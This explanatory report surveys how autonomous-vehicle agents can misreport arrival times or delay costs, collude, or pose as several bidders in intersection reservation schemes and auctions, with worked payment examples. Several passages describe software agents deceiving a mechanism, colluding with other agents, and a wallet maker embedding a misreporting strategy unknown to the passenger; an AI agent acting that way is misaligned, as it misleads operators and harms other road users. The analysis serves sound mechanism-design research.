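# Strategic manipulation of auctions and reservation schemes for autonomous vehicles and other AI agents

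## How autonomous vehicles reserve or buy passage

Autonomous intersection management uses a roadside computer to give each self-driving vehicle its own permission to cross a junction, whereas a traffic light stops and releases whole lanes. In some schemes, the vehicle's software reserves the space it needs in advance. In others, it bids money or credits, so a passenger who is late for a flight can cross ahead of someone going shopping. Because all these schemes rely on what vehicles report about themselves, an owner may gain if a vehicle reports false information, coordinates its reports with other vehicles, or poses as several vehicles. Such strategic manipulation can arise wherever software books, bids or trades for people whose interests conflict.

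An agent is software that reports, bids or acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. A vehicle's control software is an agent in this sense. A commuter is the principal of the car that drives her to work, and a taxi company is the principal of every car it runs. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns the agents' reports into an allocation and, where money changes hands, into payments. One simple mechanism lets vehicles cross in the order they ask.

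### The reservation protocol

Much of the research starts from a protocol by Dresner and Stone, two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin. *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004) described a simple version for cars that could not turn or change speed inside the junction. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008) added turns, acceleration and a fuller set of messages. The 2008 paper compares the system to a hotel's booking desk, where a guest gives an arrival time and a length of stay and the clerk accepts or declines.

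As a vehicle approaches, its agent sends a request to the intersection manager, the roadside software that grants passage through the junction. The 2004 request covered the time, speed and direction of arrival, the vehicle's top speed and acceleration limits, and its size. The 2008 request has 15 fields, including the lane, the intended turn and a flag for emergency vehicles. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2012) gives a shorter sample, in which agent D-3548 asks for passage at 08:03:15, arriving in lane 2 at 23 km/h and turning left.

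The manager then simulates the crossing. It divides the junction into a grid of square tiles and works out which tiles the vehicle would occupy at each moment, with a margin in case the vehicle runs early, late or slightly off its line. The paths conflict if another vehicle has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment. The 2008 version tries two trajectories, one at maximum acceleration and one at constant speed, before it rejects the request.

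If a trajectory is free of conflicts, the manager sends a confirmation. This gives the vehicle a reservation, which is a claim on a piece of space for a period of time. The confirmation fixes the arrival time, the lane and the acceleration inside the junction. If both trajectories fail, the manager sends a refusal. The vehicle then slows down and sends another request after a wait of up to half a second, which gets shorter as the vehicle nears the junction. No vehicle may enter without a reservation.

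The manager grants reservations first come, first served, in the order of request or, in some later systems, of reported arrival. In a 2004 simulation with one lane in each direction, Dresner and Stone measured an average delay of 0.016 seconds, against 5.8 seconds for a traffic light with a 20-second cycle. In the 2008 simulation, which had three lanes each way and some vehicles turning, the average delay was about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic.

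A car further back in a lane could book tiles that the car in front of it needed, and then neither could move. To prevent this, once the manager has refused a request, it turns down any request from further back in that lane until a nearer vehicle has its reservation. The manager cannot detect where the cars are, so it estimates each one's distance by multiplying the reported arrival speed by the time left until the reported arrival. Dresner and Stone say that vehicles could lie about their positions but have "no incentive to misrepresent" their arrival time and speed. They do not explain why, but presumably it is because a reservation binds the vehicle to the figures it gave, so a false figure gets it a slot that it cannot use.

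That reasoning is weaker where the reported figure decides a vehicle's place in the queue. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan et al., 2025) describes schedulers that sort vehicles by a timestamp, which may be the time of the request, the reported arrival time or the requested time of passage. If an agent can report an earlier time and faces no penalty for missing it, its vehicle moves up the queue.

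### What an auction changes

First come, first served can waste the junction's capacity. Vasirani and Ossowski describe a vehicle whose path crosses the paths of all the others, while the others do not obstruct each other. If that vehicle requests passage first, all the others have to wait for it, even though it would be the only one waiting if it had asked last.

The rule also does not account for delay cost, the value of a unit of waiting time to a vehicle's principal (transport economists usually say "value of time"). An auction accounts for delay cost through the bid, the sum an agent offers for its reservation. In Vasirani and Ossowski's design, the bid is one extra field in the request. The manager sells tiles in bundles because a vehicle needs every tile on its path at the right moment. It collects bids for one second, spends another second searching for the compatible set of requests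 with the highest total value, confirms those and refuses the rest, then repeats the process. In their simulations, high bidders typically had about 30% less delay than low bidders. Even vehicles with unlimited budgets had some delay, because they still had to get through the traffic ahead of them to approach the junction.

In their design, an agent may replace its bid when its estimated arrival time changes, but the new bid may not be lower than the old one. Otherwise an agent could manipulate the auction by deterring rivals with a very high bid, withdrawing it, and buying the same slot for less.

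What the winner pays matters as much as who wins. Suppose that crossing next is worth 50 cents to one passenger and 40 cents to another, and that neither passenger's agent sees the other's bid. Under pay-as-bid, the winner pays its own bid. If the second agent bids 40 cents, the first can win by bidding 50, which gains its passenger nothing, or by bidding 41, which gains its passenger 9 cents of value. The 41-cent bid is a misreport, a report that differs from the agent's true arrival time, delay cost or other private information. Bidding 41 cents also risks losing, because the other agent might have bid 45.

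Under a second-price rule, the winner pays the highest losing bid, here 40 cents. The car of the passenger in a hurry does best by bidding 50 cents, which is what the crossing is worth to her. Lowering the bid to 41 no longer saves anything, and lowering it to 35 loses a crossing she could have had for 40. Raising it to 60 could make her pay 55 if another car bid that much. A mechanism like this, in which no single agent can gain by misreporting its value, is called incentive-compatible.

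The argument covers a single item sold once. The VCG payment extends it to bundles by charging each agent for the loss its presence causes the other reporting agents, but Vasirani and Ossowski judged this too hard to compute for a junction. They used pay-as-bid instead and accepted that agents might bid below their true values, reasoning that only the auctioneer's revenue would suffer. That holds if all agents underbid by about the same proportion, but if some underbid more than others, the slot can go to the vehicle with less at stake.

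Either payment rule also needs a public or private operator to charge the vehicles for passage. *Pay for intersection priority* (2020) criticizes both formats for this because it means they are not revenue-neutral.

### The wallet agent

Because no passenger could bid by hand at every junction on a trip, *Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013) gives each vehicle a "wallet agent", software that bids for the passenger. Ideally, the passenger would set a budget, a deadline and a limit on what she will pay for each minute saved. But time gained at one junction may be lost in a jam at the next, so the value of winning any one auction is hard to calculate.

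An autonomous vehicle can bid for passage using one of three simple wallet designs. A free-rider wallet never bids. A static wallet always bids the same amount, which can be set very high for an ambulance. A "fair" wallet divides the money left by the number of junctions left. With 500 cents and ten junctions to go, it bids 50 cents. If the vehicle crosses the first junction without paying, the wallet bids about 56 cents at the next.

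In one auction design, cars further back in a lane can add to the bid of the car at the front. For example, the front car bids 30 cents and a car behind it adds 20, for a total of 50, while the best rival lane offers 40. The two winners split the 40 cents in proportion to their bids, so the front car pays 24 cents and its supporter pays 16. The supporter has to bid again when it reaches the front. Although this is a second-price auction, the usual argument for honest bidding fails. If the front car had bid 45 cents by itself, the car behind could have bid nothing and still moved up for free.

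A passenger who uses a wallet sets a budget or a deadline, and the program calculates the bid from it. A misreport may therefore come from a strategy that the software's maker chose and that the passenger knows nothing about.

### Manipulation, sabotage and error

In this report, manipulation serves the agent's principal. For example, an ordinary car could set the emergency flag in the 2008 protocol. While an emergency vehicle approaches, the manager grants reservations only to vehicles in that vehicle's lane, so the car would clear its own way and hold up traffic in the other lanes. Dresner and Stone foresaw this and suggested a secret key or a cryptographic check to prove that the vehicle is an ambulance or a fire engine.

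Agents can also manipulate a mechanism through collusion, which means coordinating to benefit themselves at the expense of others or of the mechanism's operator. For example, two commuters' cars that meet every morning could take turns bidding nothing, so that each wins cheaply on alternate days. The harm may fall on a non-participant, someone affected by the allocation who cannot or does not report to the mechanism, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb or the driver of an old car without the equipment. Under the pure reservation system, the lights stay red, so such a driver would wait indefinitely. The 2008 article includes a mixed version that gives human drivers green lights in turn.

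A saboteur aims to harm the scheme or its users and may not want to cross the junction. Flooding a junction with bookings for cars that do not exist is sabotage. Errors, such as a wrong distance reading from a sensor, a lost message or a failed brake, serve nobody's purpose.

The remedies for false bids and breakdowns have little in common. A well-chosen payment rule can make false bids unprofitable, but it does nothing about a burst tyre and may not deter someone willing to pay to cause a jam. Dresner and Stone relied on safety margins and an emergency message to deal with breakdowns. They stopped one vehicle inside a busy simulated junction with six lanes in each direction and counted the crashes that followed. When the junction manager did nothing, an average of about 91 vehicles crashed. When it stopped granting reservations and its warning reached every vehicle, the average was 1.8,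 including the stopped vehicle.

Error and manipulation can look alike to an observer. An agent that keeps making and dropping reservations might be hoarding slots for its owner, or it might be bad at estimating when it will arrive. In moderate traffic, Dresner and Stone's early driver software made about 166 reservations per vehicle on average, although nobody had programmed it to cheat. A better rule for estimating arrival cut that to about one. (These figures follow their text; the row labels in their table appear to be swapped.) Congestion and wasted slots are therefore poor evidence of manipulation until someone has checked whether the behaviour benefited the vehicle's owner.

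### Why junctions make a useful test case

At a junction, vehicles with different owners may need the same space at the same time. Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, classify crossing as a competitive problem because each self-interested vehicle tries to get the right of way as soon as possible. Driving in a tight convoy, by contrast, is collaborative because every truck saves fuel. Ownership can change whether a problem is competitive, since private cars compete for parking spaces but the cars in one company's fleet have reason to share them out sensibly.

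How much each passenger values passage is also private. Only the passenger knows whether she is about to miss a flight, so the manager has to trust her agent's report or find a rule that gives the agent a reason to report honestly. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management*, reviewed 88 articles published between 2005 and 2023 and found that most assume complete information, meaning that the players know each other's payoffs. They warn that self-interested players may misreport private information to do better. Results that assume complete information are little help in predicting such misreporting, because the payoffs are already known.

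When an auction closes every two seconds, a person can't approve each bid, so the agent acts alone on instructions it received earlier. The designer may also have to replace an exact payment rule with one that a roadside computer can calculate in time. According to *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020), researchers typically design these auctions for junctions without signals, where vehicles already reserve their paths electronically, because the auctions require real-time computing.

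Another advantage for researchers is that the results are measured in seconds and cents, so they can calculate exactly what a vehicle gained by lying and who lost by it. However, vehicles in the 2008 protocol can send only four types of message, all to the manager. AI agents that can talk to one another have many more ways to mislead or collude, so a rule that keeps vehicles honest might not work for them.

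### Use on public roads

Reservation junctions remain largely a research subject. In November 2025 Kosay and colleagues wrote that autonomous intersections were not yet in wide use, so they calibrated their model on traffic simulations. Dresner and Stone describe earlier physical trials of a system by the engineers Kolodko and Vlacic, which was close to a reservation scheme with a single tile. It ran first on robots about 30 cm across and then on small two-passenger vehicles with a top speed of 30 km/h. The system assumed that all vehicles would cooperate, so the trials could not test how selfish ones would behave.

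Auctions are at an even earlier stage. Roocroft and Rinaldi (2025) propose a second-price, sealed-bid auction in which connected vehicles bid for green time at a city's existing traffic lights, with extra weight for the kinds of transport the city wants to favour. Because junction schemes are still at an early stage, evidence about how they could be manipulated comes mostly from theory and simulation. Observations of real users gaming a scheme have to come from places where booking and bidding are already routine, such as airports and toll lanes.

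## Theory: when one vehicle gains by misreporting

Theorists who study junctions ask whether an agent, acting alone, can do better for its passenger with a false report than a true one. They assume the agent serves its passenger's interests perfectly, so every misreport in their models is deliberate. The simplest case involves two cars and no payments.

### Racing to report early

*Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) analyses two cars that need the same piece of junction at about the same time. Each car has a preferred passing time, ideally one that requires no braking or accelerating, and an earliest time it could arrive. It reports one passing time to the intersection manager. The car with the earlier report passes at its reported time. The other passes at its own reported time or once the junction is clear, whichever is later.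 A coin toss settles ties. For each car, passing a second before its preferred time is as bad as passing a second after it.

Each car in this game must cross exactly when the manager tells it to, so it cannot claim to be arriving now and then turn up later. Cars can still have a reason to lie, although a binding reservation of this kind seemed to leave Dresner and Stone's vehicles with no reason to lie about their arrival.

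Suppose crossing takes 4 seconds, car 1 wants to pass at second 10 and car 2 at second 11. If both report honestly, car 1 passes at 10 and car 2 at 14, which is 3 seconds late. Car 2 does better by reporting 9.9 and passing 1.1 seconds early. That pushes car 1 back to 13.9, so car 1 reports 9.8, and the reports keep getting earlier.

The race ends when first place comes so early that one of the cars would rather go second. If the leading car passes at time t, the other passes at t + 4. Car 2 would be 11 − t seconds early in first place and t − 7 seconds late in second place. These are equal at t = 9, so car 2 stops competing for earlier times. Car 1 would be 10 − t seconds early or t − 6 seconds late, which are equal at t = 8. Car 1 therefore passes first, at some time from 8 up to 9, and car 2 follows 4 seconds later.

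Car 1 cannot move its report back towards second 10 without losing first place, because car 2 has reported a time only slightly later than car 1's. Sayin and colleagues note that a car in car 2's position can report a time earlier than it could physically reach, since it knows that the manager will send it second.

The range from 8 to 9 holds only if both cars can arrive early enough. If car 1 cannot reach the junction before 9.5 and car 2 can, car 2 goes first, between 9 and 9.5, although it wanted to pass later than car 1.

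Sayin and colleagues calculate that the best allocation would send car 1 at 8.5 and car 2 at 12.5, each 1.5 seconds from its desired time. Honest reports cannot produce this allocation, because the manager never assigns a time earlier than the one a car reported. The deviations add up to 3 seconds either way, but splitting them evenly is better because the model assumes that discomfort rises faster than the deviation does. If discomfort is the square of the deviation, total discomfort is 4.5 with the even split and 9 with honest reports.

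To reach the even split, they propose software that asks both cars for their earliest and desired times, then submits the best pair of equilibrium reports for them. They call this strategy-proof, meaning that no car can gain by giving the software false times, but their own formula casts doubt on that. When the cars' desired times conflict and both can arrive early, the leading car's slot is the sum of the two desired times, minus 4, divided by 2. If car 1 reports a desired time of 10.9, it passes at 8.95, which is 1.05 seconds from its true desired time, instead of the 1.5 seconds it would get by reporting truthfully. Car 2 could gain as much by reporting 10.1. If both misreport this way, the software treats car 2 as the earlier car and sends it at 8.5 and car 1 at 12.5, so each passes 2.5 seconds from its true desired time.

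The proof relies on the revelation principle. Under this theorem, a designer can have software play each agent's equilibrium strategy, and the agent has no reason to lie to the software. The theorem applies when each agent's strategy depends only on its own private information. The model doesn't meet this condition because it assumes that the cars have complete information about each other, which makes the equilibrium reports depend on both cars' desired times. A false time from car 1 therefore also changes the report that the software files for car 2.

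### Charging for popular times

A toll can remove most of the incentive to report a false time. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (Sakai and Kawase, 2026) considers an automated-vehicle lane that narrows to a bottleneck. Each vehicle picks its preferred time from a menu of slots. More vehicles want the busiest times than the lane can carry, so the operator spreads them out in order of reported preference.

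Without a toll, a vehicle that wants 8:30 but would go through at 8:40 can get 8:30 by claiming to prefer an earlier time. Sakai and Kawase prove that the gain from misreporting never falls below a fixed level, however narrow the slots are.

The toll at each moment equals what the vehicles as a group would save if there were a little more capacity then. The vehicle can still get 8:30, but the higher toll outweighs the benefit of better timing. The remaining incentive to misreport comes from rounding, because a vehicle whose preferred time is near the edge of a slot may do better in the next one. The upper bound on that gain shrinks with the square of the slot width, so halving the width cuts the bound to a quarter.

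The proof requires, among other things, that peak demand stay below twice the lane's capacity. It treats each vehicle as too small to affect the toll, which would not be true of a large fleet under one owner. It also assumes that all vehicles have the same cost of being early or late, so the operator never has to find out who is in more of a hurry.

### Paying for the delay a car causes

When cars have different delay costs, VCG payments can make it worthwhile to report those costs honestly. For example, suppose three cars are at the front of their lanes, and each needs the junction to itself for 2 seconds. Each second of waiting costs car A's passenger 5 cents, B's 3 cents and C's 1 cent. The cheapest order for the group is A, B, C. Car A does not wait, B waits 2 seconds at a cost of 6 cents, and C waits 4 seconds at a cost of 4 cents.

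Each car pays for the delay it causes the others. Without A, B and C would each cross 2 seconds sooner, which is worth 6 cents to B and 2 cents to C, so A pays 8 cents. Without B, C would cross 2 seconds sooner, so B pays 2 cents. C delays no one, so it pays nothing.

A false report can help a car only by changing its place in the order. The table shows each car's cost in cents (waiting cost plus payment) for each place when the other two cars report honestly.

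| Car and true delay cost | Crosses first | Crosses second | Crosses third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5 cents a second | 0 + 8 = 8 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| B, 3 cents a second | 0 + 12 = 12 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 12 + 0 = 12 |
| C, 1 cent a second | 0 + 16 = 16 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

When every car reports honestly, each gets the place in the order with the lowest total cost to it. If A reported 2 cents, it would cross after B and its total would rise from 8 cents to 12. If B reported 6 cents, it would cross first, but it would pay 12 cents to save a wait worth only 6. To overtake a car, a passenger pays for 2 seconds at that car's reported rate and saves 2 seconds of waiting, valued at the passenger's own rate. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if the passenger's time is worth more than the other car's reported rate.

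The general proof starts with a car's payment, which is the others' delay cost with the car present minus their delay cost without it. The car cannot change the second amount, so its own delay cost plus its payment equals the whole group's delay cost minus a fixed amount. The manager already minimises the group's delay cost on the basis of the reports, so an honest report makes the manager minimise exactly what the car's passenger wants minimised, whatever the other cars report. *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025) uses the same argument for a different booking problem, in which electric vehicles reserve charging a day ahead.

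Under pay-as-bid, a car that reports honestly pays more than it needs to. Suppose each car pays its reported rate for every second it saves compared with crossing last. If car A reports honestly, it pays 20 cents, which is what it would have lost by going last, so it gains nothing by going first. If it reports 3.1 cents per second instead, it still goes first but pays only 12.4 cents. Car B can then cut its report to 1.1 and stay second, which lets A lower its report to 1.2. But B can then report 1.3 and take first place for 5.2 cents. Car A now waits behind a car whose time is worth less, and the group's waiting cost has risen from 10 cents to 14.

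The computing problem that deterred Vasirani and Ossowski from using VCG payments does not arise when cars cross one at a time, because the manager only has to sort the reports and add them up. VCG payments prevent a car from gaining by misreporting alone, but two cars that coordinate their reports can still profit.

Sayin and co-authors also designed a payment scheme in which every vehicle within range reports its value of time and the manager auctions the reservations. David Rey, Michael Levin and Vinayak Dixit, in *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, describe it as incentive-compatible only in the static sense. This means that the manager must know all the participants when it sets the payments, but at a real junction more cars keep arriving.

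### When more cars arrive

Suppose the manager fixes B's payment when B reaches the front of its lane, and car D then pulls up behind A with a delay cost of 4 cents a second. If B has reported its true delay cost of 3 cents a second, D goes ahead of it, and B waits 4 seconds and pays 2 cents, for a total cost of 14 cents. If B has instead reported 4.5 cents a second, it keeps its place, waits 2 seconds and pays the same 2 cents, for a total of 8 cents. The false report saves B's passenger 6 cents but makes D's passenger wait 2 seconds longer, which costs that passenger 8 cents.

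The static payment is the same in both cases because it depends only on the cars already waiting. By exaggerating, B gets free protection against later arrivals. If no car like D turns up, the exaggeration costs nothing, as long as B stays below A's 5 cents.

Rey, Levin and Dixit therefore also charge each car for the delay it is expected to cause future arrivals. Only the car at the front of each lane bids, and it bids once. The manager serves the highest bidder, whose lane may then stay empty or receive a car with a lower or higher bid. The manager uses the probabilities of these events to calculate W(v), the expected wait of a car that reports a delay cost of v.

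The right payment, P(v), follows from the requirement that honesty should be the cheapest choice. A car with a true delay cost of c expects a total cost of c × W(v) + P(v). If it raises its report slightly, its expected wait gets slightly shorter. The manager should charge for that saving at a rate of v per second. A car whose time is worth 7 then gains by raising its report from 6, because it buys time worth 7 at a price of 6. It would lose by going from 7 to 8, so it stops at 7. Added up from the lowest possible report, the payment is

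P(v) = ∫ x × (−W′(x)) dx, taken from the lowest report up to v.

A car's expected wait drops suddenly when its report rises above that of a car already waiting, and the payment for that drop is the time saved multiplied by the overtaken car's reported cost. Between these drops, the wait falls smoothly as the report rises, because a higher report keeps more of the cars that may arrive later behind it. The payment therefore has one part for cars already waiting and one for cars that may still arrive. The reasoning follows a 1978 result by Dolan on queues in which customers pay for priority.

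Rey, Levin and Dixit give the example of a junction with three lanes, where crossing takes 1 second and delay costs are spread evenly between $5 and $10 an hour. Each second, a car arrives in an open lane with probability 1/3. One car reports $7 an hour, or about 0.19 cents a second, and faces one higher bidder and one lower bidder. It must wait at least 1 second while the higher bidder crosses. Another higher bidder takes that car's place with probability 1/3 × 3/5 = 0.2, so the expected wait is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 seconds.

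With the lowest possible bid, the car would have expected to wait 4.12 seconds. It therefore saves 2.87 seconds, adding 1.93 seconds to the lower bidder's wait and 0.94 to the waits of future arrivals. It pays 0.32 cents for the first delay and 0.13 for the second, or 0.45 cents in all. (The formula, applied directly, gives closer to 0.15 cents for the future arrivals, so the published payment may be about 0.02 cents too low.) The cost of the car's own wait brings its total to 0.69 cents.

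A simulation then compared the cost of honest and false reports for a million cars at a four-lane junction, where each lane had a one-in-four chance of a car arriving each second. With the new payment, honest reporting had the lowest average cost in almost all cases, but with the static VCG payment, some cars could lower their total cost by misreporting.

The article contradicts itself on the direction of that misreport. Its introduction says that cars gain by bidding below their true delay cost, but in its results they gain by bidding above it, both in this simulation and in one with uneven traffic. Overbidding is more plausible. The static payments were also lower than the new ones, as expected from a rule that leaves out the cost to later arrivals and so underprices priority.

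### What the guarantee assumes

The new payment depends on the manager having the right arrival rates. In the simulation with uneven traffic, the arrival probabilities in the four lanes were 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. A simple version of the model used the average, 0.25, for every lane, and it led cars to report truthfully only in the lane where that figure was correct.

A more detailed version, which tracks each lane separately, made honest reporting the best strategy in all four, but calculating one car's payment took just under 0.1 seconds at a junction with four lanes, over 10 seconds with six and over 1,000 with eight. The simulated cars cross in 1 second, so the detailed version was already too slow for six lanes on that computer. The simple version took at most about 0.1 seconds, even with eight lanes.

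The manager must also know the distribution of delay costs. Rey, Levin and Dixit suggest that it could learn this, and the arrival rates, by watching the traffic. But it would see only the reported costs, so today's reports would affect tomorrow's payments. The proof takes the distribution as given, so it does not cover this effect. A taxi company whose cars use the same junction hundreds of times a day might still gain by accepting losses on some trips to distort what the manager learns.

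For the same reason, this guarantee is weaker than the one for cars A, B and C, where honesty was best whatever the other cars reported. Honesty is best here on average, provided that later cars report as the manager expects.

Each car bids only once, when it reaches the front of its lane. A passenger who is late for a flight but stuck behind a shopper in no hurry has no way to pay for the shopper's car to move sooner. Rey, Levin and Dixit acknowledge this limitation and doubt there is an easy way to let blocked cars place bids that would benefit them.

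The model also gives each passenger a fixed cost per second of delay. A fixed rate cannot describe someone with three minutes to spare before the last train, who loses little in the first three minutes of delay and a great deal in the next one. In a more recent traffic-light design, *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025), bids rise the longer a vehicle waits. That design still assumes each user's underlying value of time is known, so it does not address the incentive to misstate it.

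### Who keeps the money

VCG payments make honesty worthwhile by charging the cars. Cars A, B and C together pay 10 cents and bear waiting costs of 10 cents, for a total of 20 cents. If they had crossed in a random order and paid nothing, their waiting would have cost 18 cents on average. The auction therefore leaves them worse off as a group unless they get some of the money back.

*Pay for intersection priority*, by DianChao Lin and Saif Eddin Jabari, reports a similar pattern in simulation. In traffic of up to about 1,200 vehicles an hour, a second-price auction left vehicles worse off on average than first come, first served did, because the winners' payments went to the operator. In heavier traffic, vehicles gained more on average from the better ordering than they paid.

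Sharing the money equally is the obvious remedy, but it brings back the incentive to lie. If all three cars reported truthfully, each would receive 3.33 cents. If C reported 2.9 cents a second instead of 1, it would still cross last and pay nothing, but A and B would pay a total of 17.6 cents, raising C's share to 5.87 cents.

A refund gives a car no reason to misreport if the car cannot influence the refund's size. Such a refund exists for three cars that cross one at a time. Each car receives 2 seconds' worth of the lower delay cost reported by the other two. Its own report does not affect its refund, so truthful reporting is still its best strategy. Car A gets 2 cents, B gets 2 and C gets 6, which adds up to the 10 cents collected. After the refund, A pays 6 cents, B pays nothing and C receives 6.

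That solution needs at least three cars and a fixed list of participants. More generally, by a 1979 theorem of Green and Laffont, cited in Nath and Sandholm's *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016), if agents' values can take any form, no mechanism can always choose the best outcome, make honesty the best policy whatever others do, and also pay out exactly what it collects.

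Designers can balance the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee of honest reporting. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) describes a method that pays each agent the benefit its report is expected to bring the others. The others cover this payment in equal shares, so the transfers always add up to zero. But honesty is then an agent's best policy only if the agent expects the others to be honest and its beliefs about their likely values match the designer's.

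*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) proposes to balance VCG payments by leaving bidders unsure which of several payment rules applies. In one of its examples, no bidder ever pays more than under the original rule. It is unclear how long the uncertainty would last if bidding software used the same junction every day.

### When winners pay losers

Lin and Jabari avoid the problem of surplus money by having the vehicles pay each other, so the operator keeps nothing. The intersection manager uses the vehicles' reported values of time to compare the current crossing order with a better one. Vehicles that would cross sooner in the new order pay those that would cross later.

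Suppose that B is ahead of A in the current order. Swapping them saves A 2 seconds, worth 10 cents, and costs B 2 seconds, worth 6 cents. In Lin and Jabari's equations, the payment is a quarter of the sum of the gain and the loss, so A pays B 4 cents. B therefore loses 2 cents compared with keeping its place. The payment is calculated as if a coin toss would decide the order without a deal. The coin toss would cost B 3 cents on average, so the deal leaves B 1 cent better off than the coin toss would.

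The same formula gives both cars a reason to lie if they know which of them will pay. If only A lies and reports 3.1 cents a second instead of 5, the swap still goes ahead and A pays 3.05 cents instead of 4. If only B lies and reports 4.9 cents instead of 3, it receives 4.95 cents. If both lie in this way, the reported loss is larger than the reported gain, so the swap does not happen and the 4 cents it would have saved are lost.

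Lin and Jabari tested misreporting in a simulation with 1,200 vehicles an hour. One vehicle at a time gave a false value of time while the rest were honest, and its benefit tended to fall as its report moved further from the truth. Without payments between vehicles, a vehicle always gained by exaggerating. These results may be compatible with the example of A and B, because a vehicle that does not know whether it will pay or receive has little to gain from lying. A lower report reduces what it pays in some trades and what it receives in others. This deterrent would not apply to an agent that could predict its side of the next trade, but the simulation did not include one. Rey, Levin and Dixit point out that the scheme has no formal proof of incentive compatibility.

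Payments to losers could also give a car a reason to stop at a junction and collect money for letting others pass. Lin and Jabari simulated one such car, which blocked one of two lanes. It ended up worse off in every scenario, even when its time was worth only $1 an hour. Traffic built up behind it until its side of the junction began to win more of the trades, and then the stopped car had to pay as well.

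In the swap between A and B, the manager can keep A honest by charging it B's reported loss of 6 cents, which A cannot influence. The manager can keep B honest by paying it A's reported gain of 10 cents. Somebody else then has to supply the missing 4 cents. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side knows only its own value and either might value the place more, no rule for voluntary trade without outside money can both keep the two sides honest and ensure that the trade goes ahead every time it should.

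Gershkov and Schweinzer (2011) find the same kind of limit for queues in *When queueing is better than push and shove*. They show that voluntary trade with a balanced budget can never put a first-come, first-served queue into its most efficient order, but that it can if cars that don't reach a deal are served in random order. The car at the front of a fixed queue always has a place to sell, so it has a reason to exaggerate what that place is worth to it. When the order is random, nobody owns a particular place, and each car might turn out to be a buyer or a seller.

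A road authority could avoid the limit by making the scheme compulsory. With the refund described above, the three cars would report honestly and cross in the best order, and no money would be left over. But A would still pay 6 cents, even if it had arrived first and could have crossed immediately for free under first come, first served.

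## Theory: colluding bidders, fleets and false identities

An incentive-compatible mechanism protects against a bidder who lies alone, but it may not protect against two cars that change their reports together or an owner who reports through several cars.

### A deal between two cars

In the earlier example, cars A, B and C each take 2 seconds to cross and have delay costs of 5, 3 and 1 cents a second. With honest reports, A pays 8 cents, 6 of them for delaying B. If B reports 1.1 cents a second instead of 3, the order stays the same. B still waits 2 seconds, and it still pays 2 cents because its payment depends only on C's report. But A's payment falls to 4.2 cents, and A can share the 3.8-cent saving with B.

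B has to guess what C will report. If B reports zero to be sure of helping A, it drops behind C and waits 4 seconds, which costs its passenger 12 cents. A pays 2 cents and B pays nothing, so the pair's total cost is 14 cents, compared with 12.2 cents for the well-judged lie and 16 cents for honest reporting. A pair that guesses badly can therefore still gain by lying, but it also puts the cars in the wrong order, which raises the three passengers' total waiting cost from 10 cents to 14.

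If the operator keeps the payments, it loses the 3.8 cents. If the manager refunds them, C may lose that money instead. Under the three-car refund described earlier, C receives 2 seconds' worth of whichever delay cost is lower, A's or B's, as reported. B's lie cuts that refund from 6 cents to 2.2 cents, although C has reported honestly and still crosses last.

Mitra and Mutuswami (2006), in *Group Strategyproofness in Queueing Models*, study queues of this kind and distinguish two standards of protection against groups. The weaker standard rules out joint lies that make every member of the group better off. The three-car refund scheme meets it, since B's lie helps A but leaves B no better or worse off. The stronger standard also rules out lies that help some members and hurt none, such as B's. They prove that no mechanism can meet the stronger standard while always picking the best order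 and never running a deficit. With four or more cars, they find that no mechanism can meet even the weaker standard while always picking the best order and paying out exactly what it collects, at least if payments vary smoothly with the reports.

The weaker standard offers little protection if A can pay B afterwards, because then both gain. Cars with digital wallets to pay for passage could presumably pay each other too.

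### When one company owns both cars

A taxi company that owns both A and B can have its software lower B's report without any agreement between bidders, because the company pays both bills. This leaves no message to intercept or side payment to trace.

The manager can remove the motive by treating the fleet as one bidder and charging it only for the harm it does to others. The fleet makes C wait 4 seconds, when C would otherwise cross at once. That delay costs C 4 cents, so the fleet pays 4 cents. The table compares this with the other arrangements, in cents.

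| How A and B report | Waiting cost of A and B | Payments by A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately and honestly | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Separately, with B reporting 1.1 | 6 | 6.2 | 12.2 |
| Separately, with B reporting 0 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| As one fleet, honestly | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The fleet does best by declaring that it owns both cars and reporting their true delay costs. The usual argument for honesty under VCG payments then applies to the fleet as a whole.

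This works only if the manager knows which vehicles share an owner. If A and B have different owners but pose as a fleet, their joint payment falls from 10 cents to 4. The manager also stops charging them for delaying each other, so B can report 6 cents a second and go ahead of A for free. A real fleet would not do this, because it would delay its own more urgent passenger.

Moulin (2007), in *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs*, proves a related limit for a server that sees each job's length but not its owner. If all users lose the same amount per unit of waiting time and the server takes the shortest jobs first, no system of fees can prevent both the merging and the splitting of jobs. A junction manager that sees only the vehicles would face a similar choice between overcharging real fleets and giving false fleets a discount.

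### One bidder under several names

In the simple queue, a fleet that hides its common ownership pays more than one that declares it. This changes when a vehicle needs several slots together. Suppose a platoon, two trucks driving in close formation, needs two adjacent slots and gains nothing from one alone. The pair is worth 120 cents to the platoon's owner, and a rival platoon offers 100 cents for it.

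As one bidder, the first platoon bids 120 cents and pays 100, the value that the rival loses. If it registers its trucks as two unrelated vehicles, each can bid 90 cents for one slot. The manager accepts both bids because their total of 180 cents exceeds the rival's 100. The other bidders would get a value of 100 cents without the first truck and get 90 with it, so the truck pays the difference of 10 cents. The second truck pays 10 for the same reason. This cuts the owner's bill from 100 cents to 20, and bids of 100 cents each would cut it to zero.

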